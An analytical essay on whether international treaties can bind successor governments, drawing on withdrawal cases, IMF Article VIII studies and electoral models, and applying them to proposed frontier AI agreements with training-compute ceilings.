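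The INF Treaty lasted much longer. The next four US presidents kept it, and Russia took over Soviet duties when the Soviet Union dissolved. The Obama administration accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, and the Trump administration gave that breach as its reason for leaving in 2019. Leaving because a partner has cheated is different from leaving to put off a burden, although the US still chose to leave rather than press for compliance. The two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, and the treaty's collapse did not bring those back. Later governments have less to undo when a treaty mainly requires a single step that the signing governments can finish themselves. A duty to fund a testing institute every year would not have that protection.

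One country's withdrawal from a treaty can lead another to leave, as happened with the Open Skies Treaty. The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of restricting flights. Russia began its own withdrawal in 2021, complaining that America's allies might share the information they collected with the United States. Biden had criticized the American withdrawal as a candidate, but his administration decided in May 2021 not to rejoin.

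The American withdrawals of 2026 went much further. On 7 January Trump ordered departments to pull out of 66 international organizations, including the 1992 UN climate convention, on which both Kyoto and Paris rest. The Senate had approved that convention, and withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice. Leaving many of the other bodies meant only that the United States would stop attending and paying. When Congress authorized WHO membership in 1948, it allowed withdrawal only if the country gave a year's notice and paid its dues for the current year. The administration waited out the year but left about $260 million unpaid, which suggests that such conditions have little effect if nobody can enforce them.

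Countries sometimes leave a treaty because their circumstances have changed rather than because a new government has different views. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines between December 2025 and February 2026. They gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as the reason, and the governments that had joined the treaty might well have left it too. If the treaty had barred withdrawal, these countries would have been held to a promise they made when they were safer.

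New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without either country having withdrawn. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed on the extension two days before the treaty would have expired. Russia stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges in 2023. A fixed term is the wrong default for a government worried about procrastination, because it requires later governments to agree on a new treaty, and a successor who puts off negotiating ends up with none.

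These cases make treaties look more fragile than they are, because nobody reports that a government has stayed in one. The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organizations between 1945 and the late 2010s. Their 2019 study found that countries were more likely to leave when their foreign-policy preferences had diverged from those of other members, or when other members had left. Nationalism at home was not the main driver. In their 2025 book, they conclude that leaving damages a country's reputation and its other cooperation, much as Schmidt found for treaties. However, a country may stay in a treaty without complying with it, or comply with one that requires nothing new.

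### Do treaties change behaviour or attract the willing?

Suppose three governments each plan to spend 10 million a year on inspecting laboratories, and three others each plan to spend 4 million. The first three sign a treaty that requires 10 million. A year later, every signatory complies and spends two and a half times as much as each non-signatory, but the treaty has changed nothing. This selection problem affects most studies of treaties.

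Political scientists have debated this question most thoroughly over a rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country that accepts Article VIII of the Fund's treaty promises not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions with foreigners. The rule is useful for studying commitment because a country can't formally withdraw its acceptance. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had accepted Article VIII were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than comparable countries that had not.

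Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalyzed Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. In the raw figures, countries imposed restrictions in 26% of the years after they had signed Article VIII and in 76% of the years in which they had not. But much of the change came about four years before signing, when the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. From then until they signed, these countries behaved no differently from existing signatories, after accounting for other measured differences. The IMF usually urged countries to lift their restrictions before accepting Article VIII.

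Some reasons for signing, such as a government's belief in open markets, are hard to measure. Von Stein therefore used a statistical model that estimates both how likely each country was to sign and how likely it was to restrict, and allows unmeasured causes to affect both decisions. Her results suggested that whatever made countries sign also made them less likely to restrict. She concluded that the legal commitment itself did little to constrain them.

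Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract willing governments and still constrain them later, when conditions are harder. A government may also lift its restrictions before signing because it intends to sign, in which case the treaty is partly responsible for the early change. Von Stein had anticipated this and thought it unlikely, because countries behaved better in the year they signed than afterwards. A government that cared about its reputation as a signatory would have had little reason to behave worse after signing.

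Simmons and Hopkins also disputed the statistics. They put von Stein's estimate of the effect at 13 points, about half of Simmons's, but attributed little of the gap to selection. In countries that had imposed restrictions in the previous year, allowing for selection lowered the estimate only from 13.7 points to 9.8. Most of the rest of the gap came from technical choices, especially how each study handled the time since a country's last restriction. They also argued that von Stein's estimator would not converge on the correct value however much data it had. This slightly weakens their own comparison, because the 9.8 comes from that estimator.

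They instead paired similar countries. They took 66 countries that signed during the period and looked for others with the same record of restrictions over four years and a similar estimated chance of signing. They also compared signs of political will, such as whether a country had opened to foreign capital. Between 42 and 47 signatories had a usable match. In the year after signing, a signatory was 24.2 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

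The evidence makes some constraining effect likely, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, and pairing can't remove unmeasured differences. It is also weak evidence about later governments, because the government that signed will often still be in office one year after signing. In von Stein's chart, restrictions become somewhat more common from about two years after signing, when more signatories would have new governments. Neither study separates countries where the government had changed from those where it had not, although the same data would probably allow this.

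### Treaty effects and enforcement

The broadest evidence on whether treaties work comes from Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Over ten years, as Hoffman described in an article for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail for the team to combine them, according to an interview in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*

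Hoffman and colleagues found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights and other subjects mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators control that seemed able to improve the results, and Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, recommend using them more. Trade agreements usually have such mechanisms, but they also have the support of domestic exporters, who lose money if a partner retaliates. It is hard to know how much an enforcement clause would achieve in a treaty without that kind of support.

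The environmental results fit other research. Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, cite several evaluations that found European air pollution agreements, including the Helsinki and Oslo protocols on sulphur, had not reduced pollution beyond what would have happened anyway. They note that environmental agreements generally lack effective monitoring or enforcement. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is an exception because it permits trade sanctions.

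However, an average effect of zero would not rule out lock-in. Suppose the three willing governments from the earlier example lose office to successors who would rather spend 7 million on inspections. If the treaty keeps spending at 10 million, it has done what the original governments wanted, even though spending never rises. Comparing spending before and after signature would show no effect. Comparing signatories with similar countries would show the effect only if the evaluation ran long enough to include the new governments.

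Hoffman and colleagues also found that the treaties that worked seem to have done so through socialization and shared norms rather than through longer-term legal processes. This is less encouraging for lock-in, because a government that signs a treaty to bind whoever is in office ten years later depends heavily on those legal processes.

### Evidence of lock-in

A few studies have tested directly whether treaties commit governments. *Do Gatt Rules Help Governments Make Domestic Commitments?* (Staiger and Tabellini, 1999) compares two kinds of US government decisions on whether to shield an industry from imports. In the Tokyo Round, the GATT trade negotiations of the 1970s, the government chose which industries to exclude from a general tariff cut. At other times it granted industries temporary protection under GATT's "escape clause".

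The government faced much the same temptation in the Tokyo Round as in its escape-clause decisions, since protection helps workers and firms hurt by imports but makes the economy less efficient. *The Economics of GATT* (Staiger 1999) explains that GATT rules limited the government's freedom to reverse its Tokyo Round decisions but not its escape-clause decisions. If the rules made promises credible, the government should have paid more attention to economic costs in the Tokyo Round. Staiger and Tabellini found that the cost of distorting production did have more influence on which industries it protected in that round.

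This design avoids much of the selection problem because the same country made both kinds of decision. But the industries were not assigned at random. Those seeking relief under the escape clause had to show that imports were harming them, so they may have differed from the industries in the Tokyo Round. More important here, the promise was to the private sector. The study is evidence that an international rule can help a government resist a temptation it foresees, but it does not test whether the rule would constrain a later president who wanted a different policy.

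Research on new democracies deals more directly with later governments. Edward Mansfield and Jon Pevehouse argued in 2006 that leaders of democratizing countries join international organizations to make it harder for anyone, themselves included, to roll back reform. Using membership data from 1965 to 2000, they found that countries becoming more democratic were more likely to join. This supports the claim that governments try to bind their successors, but it does not show that joining stops later governments from reversing reform.

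Harstad cites an earlier study by Pevehouse, which found that membership of regional organizations was associated with transitions to democracy between 1950 and 1992. One possible reason, Harstad suggests, is that agreements limit rulers' freedom to sell off natural resources, so there is less to gain from seizing power. Selection is a problem here too, because neighbours may have been more willing to admit countries where democracy was likely to last.

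Individual cases give mixed evidence. When General Lino Oviedo defied Paraguay's elected president in April 1996, the United States and Paraguay's partners in the Mercosur trade bloc (Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay) pressed him to back down, and the coup failed. The officers who seized power in Greece in 1967 faced pressure from the Council of Europe over torture and political detention. In December 1969, when the other members were about to suspend Greece, the officers announced that Greece would withdraw. It rejoined in 1974, after the regime fell.

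## When can tying a successor's hands do harm?

Harstad and Kessler assume that a government signs a treaty because it wants its successors to comply, and that it has chosen a sensible duty for them. But a government may sign mainly to win the next election, or set a duty that turns out far too high or too low. Even if the duty is right, later voters may object that they had no say in it.

### Treaties designed to win votes

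In a model by Battaglini and Harstad, one country's pollution harms another, and the two governments negotiate a treaty that sanctions the polluter if it doesn't clean up. The polluting country then holds an election, and the winner decides whether to comply or accept the sanction. The candidates are a green party, which finds compliance less burdensome than the median voter does, and a brown party, which finds it more burdensome. Both need to win over the median voter, whose views are in the middle of the range of opinion.

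Suppose the green party puts the cost of compliance at 4, the median voter at 6 and the brown party at 8. (These figures illustrate the model and do not come from the paper.) A party in office complies if the sanction would cost more than compliance.

| Sanction | Green party in office | Brown party in office | Median voter's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Defies, voter loses the sanction | Defies, voter loses the sanction | Neither |
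| Just above 4 | Complies, voter loses 6 | Defies, voter loses about 4 | Brown |
| Just below 8 | Complies, voter loses 6 | Defies, voter loses about 8 | Green |
| Above 8 | Complies, voter loses 6 | Complies, voter loses 6 | Neither |

A sanction above 8 makes the treaty strong, since both parties would comply. The candidates would then act alike in office, as they would with no treaty, so the issue wins neither of them votes. A sanction between 4 and 8 makes the treaty weak, because only the green party would comply. A green government gains the most votes from a sanction just below 8, and a brown government from one just above 4. So even a government that intends to break a treaty can gain by signing it. Ornati, in *International Environmental Agreements and Domestic Politics*, also finds that a government with little concern for the environment can improve its election chances by committing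 to a treaty, although it loses some freedom to set policy.

A weak treaty can be worse than none. Suppose the other country gains 10 if the polluter complies and can impose the sanction at no cost to itself. A strong treaty is worth 10 − 6 = 4 to that country and the median voter together. If a green government with a 60% chance of re-election signs a weak treaty, its expected value to the two together is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 8 = −0.8.

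Whether a government would do this depends on how much it values office and how many votes the treaty changes. If the weak treaty raises the green party's chance of re-election from 50% to 60%, the paper's formula implies that the party must value office at more than 56 to prefer the weak treaty to a strong one, which is more than five times the other country's whole gain from compliance. If the treaty raises the chance to 90%, the party need only value office at 3.5. The incentive is therefore powerful only for treaties that many voters care about.

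Electoral motives also make the promises bigger. When Battaglini and Harstad let the parties choose how much to clean up, the incumbent raises the target to offset the chance that its rival will win and only partly comply. Suppose the incumbent would promise 16 units if it faced no election, and its rival has a 40% chance of winning and would fall 5 units short of the target. With a quadratic benefit, the incumbent promises 16 + 0.4 × 5 = 18 units. Expected effort is still 16, so the higher target adds nothing on average. If office is valuable enough and the parties' preferences are not too far apart, a brown government may even promise more than a green one would.

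A government that wants its rival to break a treaty may also hold back worthwhile investment in technology that makes compliance cheaper, because the technology could persuade both political parties to comply and so remove the difference between them. If sanctions are costly to both countries, the government may instead invest too much in technology to avoid using sanctions. The abstract of Battaglini and Harstad's 2020 article emphasizes this second case, in which treaties rely too much on technology and too little on sanctions. If the model applied to AI safety treaties, such a government might be slow to fund cheaper ways of testing AI systems.

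### How well the electoral theory fits

Battaglini and Harstad's main example is the Kyoto Protocol. American negotiators at first aimed to return emissions to their 1990 level, but after Vice President Al Gore took charge they accepted a 7% cut. According to a senior official involved, Gore was planning to run for president in 2000 and expected climate policy to win votes. George W. Bush won that election and abandoned plans to ratify.

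Kyoto was a weak treaty in the model's sense only if a Gore victory would have made compliance likely. This is doubtful because ratification needed two thirds of the Senate, which had voted 95–0 in July 1997 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries. Perhaps neither candidate could have carried out the treaty.

New Zealand and Australia fit the theory better. In both cases, a conservative government negotiated the protocol and a Labour government ratified it, in 2002 in New Zealand and in 2007 in Australia. In Japan, however, the conservative party that negotiated the protocol also ratified it.

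Battaglini and Harstad also studied 31 environmental agreements and 151 countries between 1976 and 2001. They found that more democratic countries were more likely to sign an agreement in its first five years. Harstad and Kessler use the same pattern to support self-commitment, so we can't use it to determine which motive led countries to sign.

The two theories differ more over what happens after signing. If incumbents sign weak treaties to win votes, treaties should achieve less in democracies. Battaglini and Harstad tested this with seven air pollution treaties and the carbon dioxide emissions of 143 countries from 1960 to 2011. In simple regressions, treaties seemed to cut emissions more in democracies, contrary to the theory. The result reversed when Battaglini and Harstad allowed for lasting differences between countries. The second method is more reliable, but the finding supports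 the theory only weakly because its sign depends on the method, and these treaties mostly affect carbon dioxide indirectly.

Governments often delay costly ratifications until after elections, according to Cazals and Sauquet (2015), cited in Spycher's *Elections and Political Polarisation* (2024). Leaving a treaty unratified gives voters a choice between the parties, but a government would also delay if it feared that the cost would lose it votes.

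### A treaty that only the rival would ratify

Harstad and Kessler describe a variant of this model, the "treaty as a trap", which Sarah Spycher developed in 2022. A brown government negotiates an unpopular treaty that it would never ratify but that a green successor would. Voters who dislike the treaty then have a reason to keep the brown government in office.

In her 2024 version, Spycher gives a different reason for signing a treaty that only the rival would ratify. When the parties are far apart and office is not very valuable, the brown government signs such a treaty as insurance against losing. It picks the weakest treaty that a green successor would still accept. Spycher assumes that a ratified treaty fixes emissions exactly, so the green successor may have to cut less at home than it would have done alone, in return for cuts abroad. She relaxes this assumption in an extension.

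Most treaties in Spycher's model have a less cynical purpose. A government often prefers a treaty that both parties would ratify, because the policy then survives an election defeat. But a green government has much more difficulty finding such a treaty. In her numerical example, it can find one only if each party's concern for environmental damage is within about 20% of the median voter's, while for a brown government the gap can be more than 50%. In a later version of the paper, Spycher (2026) adds that brown governments can shift some of the burden of cutting emissions to other countries.

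In Battaglini and Harstad's model, the remedy is a sanction large enough to make both parties comply. A government that sincerely wants to bind its successors would choose one anyway. But strong treaties are harder to bring into force. Spilker and Koubi studied 220 environmental agreements and 162 countries between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries were less likely to ratify "hard" treaties, although the wider evidence on enforcement terms is mixed.

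An ambitious target with a penalty that the less willing party would willingly accept is a more useful warning sign than the date on which duties begin. Starting the duties after the next election works best both for a government that wants to commit itself and for one that wants to divide the candidates, so the date can't be used to tell these motives apart.

Using a safety treaty for electoral advantage would do more harm than good in AI policy only if many voters chose between parties over the treaty and the parties disagreed about keeping it. The parties may already disagree in the United States, where Trump opposes international regulation and at least one Democrat in Congress has called for a pause. It is less clear whether many votes depend on the issue. The damage would be greatest if other countries relaxed their own precautions because they expected the treaty to hold.

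### When the right amount of safety changes

A government that sincerely wants its successors to comply may still bind them to the wrong duty. Suppose the ideal safety effort in five years will be either 10 + s or 10 − s, with equal chance, where s is the size of the surprise (not the spillover ratio). The successor will know which it is, but because of its present bias (β = 0.7) it will deliver only 70% of the ideal. The loss is the square of the gap between actual and ideal effort.

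If the successor is free to choose, it always falls 30% short, and the expected loss is 0.09 × (100 + s²). A fixed duty of 10 is wrong by s in both cases, so its loss is s². The fixed duty is better if

s² < 9 + 0.09s²

which means that s must be below about 3.1. The present bias matters a great deal here. If the successor delivered 90% of the ideal, the limit would be about 1, and if it delivered half, the limit would be about 5.8.

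A minimum duty is often better than either. It stops the successor from doing too little when the ideal is low, but lets it do more when the ideal is high.

| Size of surprise (s) | Loss if the successor is free | Loss with a fixed duty of 10 | Loss with the best minimum duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 (minimum of 10) |
| 3 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 7.6 (minimum of 7) |
| 5 | 11.3 | 25.0 | 10.1 (minimum of 5) |

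The best minimum falls as the surprise grows. When s = 5, it commits the successor to only half the effort expected on average, and it does about a tenth better than having no treaty.

In the example, too much safety effort is as bad as too little. If a shortfall did four times as much harm as an excess of the same size, the fixed duty of 10 would be better than freedom for any s up to about 4.1. People who think that AI could cause a catastrophe should therefore accept more rigidity, up to a limit.

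Economists have mostly studied this trade-off in public budgets. Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks*, build on work by Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos (2006). In both papers, a present-biased government privately learns the current value of public spending. A rule could prescribe the right spending for each situation if everyone could see this value, and a government without the bias would need no rule. But a government that wants to overspend can claim that its needs are high, and nobody can check. A government bound by an AI treaty might similarly claim that a new generation of models was safe.

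### Escape clauses and reviews

An escape clause lets a government do less than a treaty normally requires in certain circumstances. In the example with s = 3, suppose a treaty requires an effort of 13 but allows 7 if the government declares that the ideal is low. When the ideal is really 13, the successor would prefer 9.1, which is closer to 7 than to 13, so it falsely declares that the ideal is low. It therefore does 7 whether the ideal is high or low, and the expected loss is 18, almost twice the loss with no treaty.

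With s = 5, the choice is between 15 and 5. When the ideal is 15, the successor wants 10.5, which is slightly closer to 15 than to 5, so it tells the truth and the treaty produces the ideal effort every time. The clause is therefore most open to abuse when the exemption is modest. In reality, risk has many possible levels rather than two, and a government can usually find a small exaggeration that suits it.

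A charge for using the clause can solve this problem. If the successor judges each duty by its squared distance from the effort it prefers, then with s = 3 any charge between 10.8 and 61.2 would deter a false claim but not a true one. In 2001, B. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner similarly argued that escape clauses make trade agreements easier to reach and more durable when governments face unpredictable pressure at home, as long as a government pays something each time it uses one. In trade, this payment may compensate the other members, so it isn't wasted. An AI treaty might require a country that claimed an exemption to fund or accept extra inspections.

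Governments tend to abandon binding rules even when the rules have no escape clause. Eighty countries had fiscal rules in 2009, up from seven in 1990, and some include formal escape clauses. Halac and Yared note that France and Germany abandoned their rules less formally in 2003.

When a government breaks a commitment in an emergency without a formal exemption, noncompliance can last a long time. *A Theory of Fiscal Responsibility and Irresponsibility* (Halac and Yared, 2025) models a borrowing limit enforced only by the behaviour of later governments. Governments usually obey the limit but may break it in a severe crisis, and their successors then overspend until another crisis restores discipline. If AI policy worked the same way, a single emergency could end compliance for years, whereas a formal exemption with an end date would leave the treaty in place.

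Regular reviews are another way to adapt a treaty. The harm they do depends on how well present conditions predict future ones. If this year's conditions don't help predict next year's, a government loses nothing by rewriting the rule every year, provided it sets each year's rule before it learns what that year will bring. Governments are tempted to relax this year's duties rather than next year's, so a review should set duties for a later period and leave the current ones unchanged.

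Frequent rewriting has a drawback if conditions persist. In Halac and Yared's 2014 paper, the best long-term rule follows high spending today with excessively lax rules tomorrow. This deters a government whose needs are low from overspending, because its needs will probably still be low tomorrow and it wants its successors to be disciplined then. But when tomorrow comes, everyone would rather cancel the lax period, and if governments expect that, the threat no longer restrains them today. The risk from AI probably persists from one year to the next, so annual renegotiation could weaken a treaty even if each review were sensible on its own.

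What happens if a review fails also matters. If the duty then lapses, it has the same weakness as New START's fixed term. If it continues, a government gains nothing by delaying, but the members may be stuck with an obsolete rule.

A training compute threshold fixed by treaty can become outdated as algorithms improve. Developers can then build equally capable models with less computation, so a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would gradually miss models it was meant to cover. A technical committee could lower the threshold without a new treaty, but a later government could appoint lenient members, and other countries might struggle to tell an honest revision from backsliding. Setting the threshold with a formula based on published measurements would be harder to manipulate, but the measurements can become outdated too.

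If successors deliver 70% of the ideal effort on AI policy, the loss of flexibility from a fixed duty would outweigh the gain from commitment only if the ideal effort varied by more than roughly a third in either direction. Variation that large seems quite likely for a numerical limit on training, given how fast the technology changes. It seems less likely for a duty to keep a testing institute at a minimum size, because governments would want some ability to test models whether the risk turned out to be high or low.

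### What later voters are owed

Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that one generation has no right to bind another, and that every law should expire after nineteen years. This objection applies more strongly to treaties than to ordinary laws, because a newly elected majority can't end a treaty just by repealing a statute.

The timing of a self-committing treaty makes this worse. Its duties begin after the signing government's term, so the voters who elected that government may approve a burden they don't expect to bear for years. Some governments also have a reason to sign shortly before an election. According to Spycher's summary of Buisseret and Bernhardt's 2018 model, *Re-election and Renegotiation*, a government that favours an agreement reaches one only if the election is near enough. In that model, at least, the election's winner can renegotiate.

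Harstad and Kessler's turnover formula measures what the governing party gains, not what citizens gain, so it doesn't answer the objection. In the laboratory example, a benefit of 7 cost a party 8 in office but only 3.2 out of it. Suppose the party in office would have spent the money on schools that its voters wanted and that were worth 8 to the public. The laboratory is then a bad bargain, and a treaty that forced a successor to build it would mainly override the priorities of the successor's voters. But if the extra 4.8 consists of perks for politicians, the public gives up only 3.2 for a benefit of 7, so it gains from a binding treaty. The case for binding later governments is also stronger if voters themselves are present-biased and would endorse the treaty when they look further ahead.

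One reply to the objection is that governments can still lawfully withdraw. If a treaty has a one-year notice period, new voters who reject it are bound for only about a year. This answers much of the objection but also gives up much of the commitment, because an exit easy enough to satisfy every new majority is also easy enough for any government that only wants to postpone the cost of complying. The reply is weaker where rejoining is harder than leaving, since one government's withdrawal then limits the next government's choices too.

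Another reply is that later citizens bear the harm of delay. Madison told Jefferson in 1790 that people inherit improvements as well as burdens, and that a generation may take on debts mainly for the benefit of those who come after. Inaction also restricts later voters, who can't go back and train the staff if today's government leaves the country unable to test dangerous models. But excessive caution harms them too, for example when a pause delays medical treatments. Concern for later citizens is therefore a stronger reason to bind governments against irreversible harm than to bind them in general.

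A government can also seek its opponents' consent. If the main opposition party votes to ratify a treaty, the party that may win the next election has accepted its duties in advance. This is more democratic and probably more durable, but Spilker and Koubi found that countries were less likely to ratify treaties that needed a legislative supermajority. A departing government can achieve little without the legislature. President Clinton signed the treaty creating the International Criminal Court on 31 December 2000, three weeks before he left office. The Senate never approved it, and in May 2002 the Bush administration told the UN that the United States did not intend to join.

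A treaty can lock in a policy that voters have good reason to reject, even if, as Harstad argues, international cooperation and democracy tend to strengthen each other.

In AI policy, tying a successor's hands would do more harm than good if later voters knew much more about the risk, rejected the duty for that reason, and could not leave the agreement before it did serious damage. Requiring a year's notice before leaving would do little harm if the duty were to fund a testing institute, because the country could lose at most about a year of that budget. The same notice period would be more dangerous if the duty were to pause AI training. If the pause proved unnecessary, people would lose a year of useful AI services, and if a rival were secretly breaking it, a year might be too long to wait.

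## How are proposed frontier AI agreements designed?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the most detailed draft agreement on frontier AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its fifteen articles would stop large training runs and let a member leave on a year's notice. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects catastrophe if developers use present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task.

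One draft agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. This limit is a hundredth of the threshold at which Biden's executive order required a report, and developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

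These three figures have not changed since, and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 repeats them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a conference version under the same title in July, and still judge that the proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, carries a variant called *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has the same ceilings but puts a larger council in charge.

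*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposed a milder agreement, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in March 2025. It relies on audits and sets no fixed limit on the size of a training run. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes a ceiling on training compute as given and asks how it should end.

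| | MIRI agreement | Variant from the book's website | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Finke's scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval needed above 10²²; limits on research | Same ceilings; wider limits on research | Audits above a threshold with no figure yet; pause if the risk is unacceptable | A ceiling on training compute, with no figure |
| Founding members | United States and China | No named founders; permanent Security Council members have council seats | Must include the United States and China | NATO members and China |
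| Outsiders | No access to AI chips; sanctions; force as a last resort | Same | Trade and shared benefits as the most promising incentives | Pressure to sign |
| Verification | Chip register, inspectors on site, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers | Similar, through a new agency | Chip sales, cloud providers' reports, remote sensing, inspections | Left to other work |
| Who changes the threshold | Technical body, if neither the US nor China vetoes | Technical body, with a majority of a 15-member council | AI safety institutes | The parties, under conditions that a new body proposes |
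| Duration | Unlimited | Unlimited | Not specified | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Exit | 12 months' notice, and surrender of AI chips | Same | Not specified | Four months' notice, after extraordinary events |
| Type | Fixed-mandate | Fixed-mandate | Fixed-mandate, though institutes can revise the threshold | Fixed-mandate at first, then open |
| When costs begin | On entry into force | On entry into force | No schedule | At the start |

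### Why the ceilings count computation

The proposal limits the amount of computation used in training, which developers can state in advance. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training according to what the finished system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, and a test afterwards may come too late.

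Computation is also easier to police than software. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines TSMC needs. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with computing power equal to about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Domestic authorities would have to find smaller data centres through sales records, compulsory reporting and inspections.

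Under the MIRI draft, owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to house them in a monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no private individuals. At full speed, 16 H100s perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴. A developer who stayed below the limit on chips would therefore need a long time to exceed the limit on training.

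Any particular compute threshold is much harder to defend than the use of FLOP as the unit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP in other proposals, a ten-thousandfold range. Some proposals have several tiers. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, for example, would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

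Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, so they propose a low limit. This is sensible if setting the limit too high could be catastrophic, but a later government could argue, with some justification, that the number is arbitrary.

A ceiling on training compute does not limit some improvements. Since late 2024, developers have made models more capable by letting them compute for longer when answering a question, which may add little to the total compute used in training. Scher and colleagues see this as a sign that their approach could become less effective if governments delay.

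### How better algorithms erode a fixed ceiling

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Anson Ho and others that algorithmic improvements cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. The table shows what this trend would mean for the MIRI draft if it continued.

| Years after the ceiling takes effect | Computation that a model at the ceiling would have needed at the start | Computation needed to match the best model permitted at the start | Time for that on 16 H100s at full speed |
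|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

After four years, the ceiling would allow models almost as capable as those that needed 10²⁶ FLOP when it took effect. Soon afterwards, anyone with 16 chips could train a model as good as the best one originally permitted, and they wouldn't need approval because the training run would use less than 10²² FLOP.

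Progress may also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. A jump like that could weaken the agreement before its members could respond.

The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training methods, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. If these limits slowed the annual improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.5, the hundredfold gain that makes approval unnecessary would take more than eleven years instead of about four.

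Enforcing limits on AI research would be much harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview and track many of them. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a handful of researchers with ordinary computers might find a new method. The draft agreement relies on interviews, auditors inside high-risk organizations, and asylum for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues accept that some progress would probably continue despite these measures, and want the technical body to test new models so that it can lower the ceiling on training compute.

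### Who may lower the ceiling

In the MIRI draft, the technical body can propose a lower ceiling, and its director-general can impose one immediately if waiting would be a security risk. An emergency change lasts thirty days, after which it needs approval from an executive council. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can refuse.

This arrangement protects the agreement against a successor government that wants to relax it, because the United States could not raise the ceiling without China's consent. But a government that only wants to put off the burden of a tighter limit can easily do so without breaking or leaving the agreement. It can refuse to lower the ceiling, which will permit more capable models as algorithms improve. If one US president blocked every change for a four-year term, the ceiling would end up permitting models that would have needed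 81 times as much computation at the start of the term.

An obvious remedy is a ceiling that falls automatically each year unless the members vote to stop it, but none of the four proposals includes one. With such a ceiling, a government that wanted to delay tightening it would need the other members' agreement. The rate of decline would be a guess, however, and if algorithms improved more slowly than expected, the ceiling would become stricter than intended.

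Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could also each veto inspections on their own territory. A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours once the council calls a "challenge inspection", but the council can call one only by consensus. If either country blocked an inspection, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies, which the draft encourages both to use.

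In the draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries decide on inspections and the ceiling by majority vote, and no country has a veto. A single successor government would find this arrangement harder to obstruct, but it is hard to imagine either leading power letting other countries outvote it on the use of its own chips.

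The two texts differ almost as much on amendments. The United States and China could amend the MIRI agreement on their own, and the new terms would apply to every member. In the other draft, every party must accept changes to the main text, but a change that the council recommends passes if no party rejects it within 90 days.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty lets the AI safety institutes set the threshold, so a future government could influence the threshold through its appointments. The proposal has no rule for what happens when the institutes disagree.

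### When should the limits end?

MIRI's draft agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades, and they suggest conditions for lifting it. These include years of success in solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue what people want), strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious project under global supervision. But the draft doesn't make any of these a legal requirement for lifting the halt. Members would hold a review conference every three years, and the limits would stay in place until the council agreed to change them.

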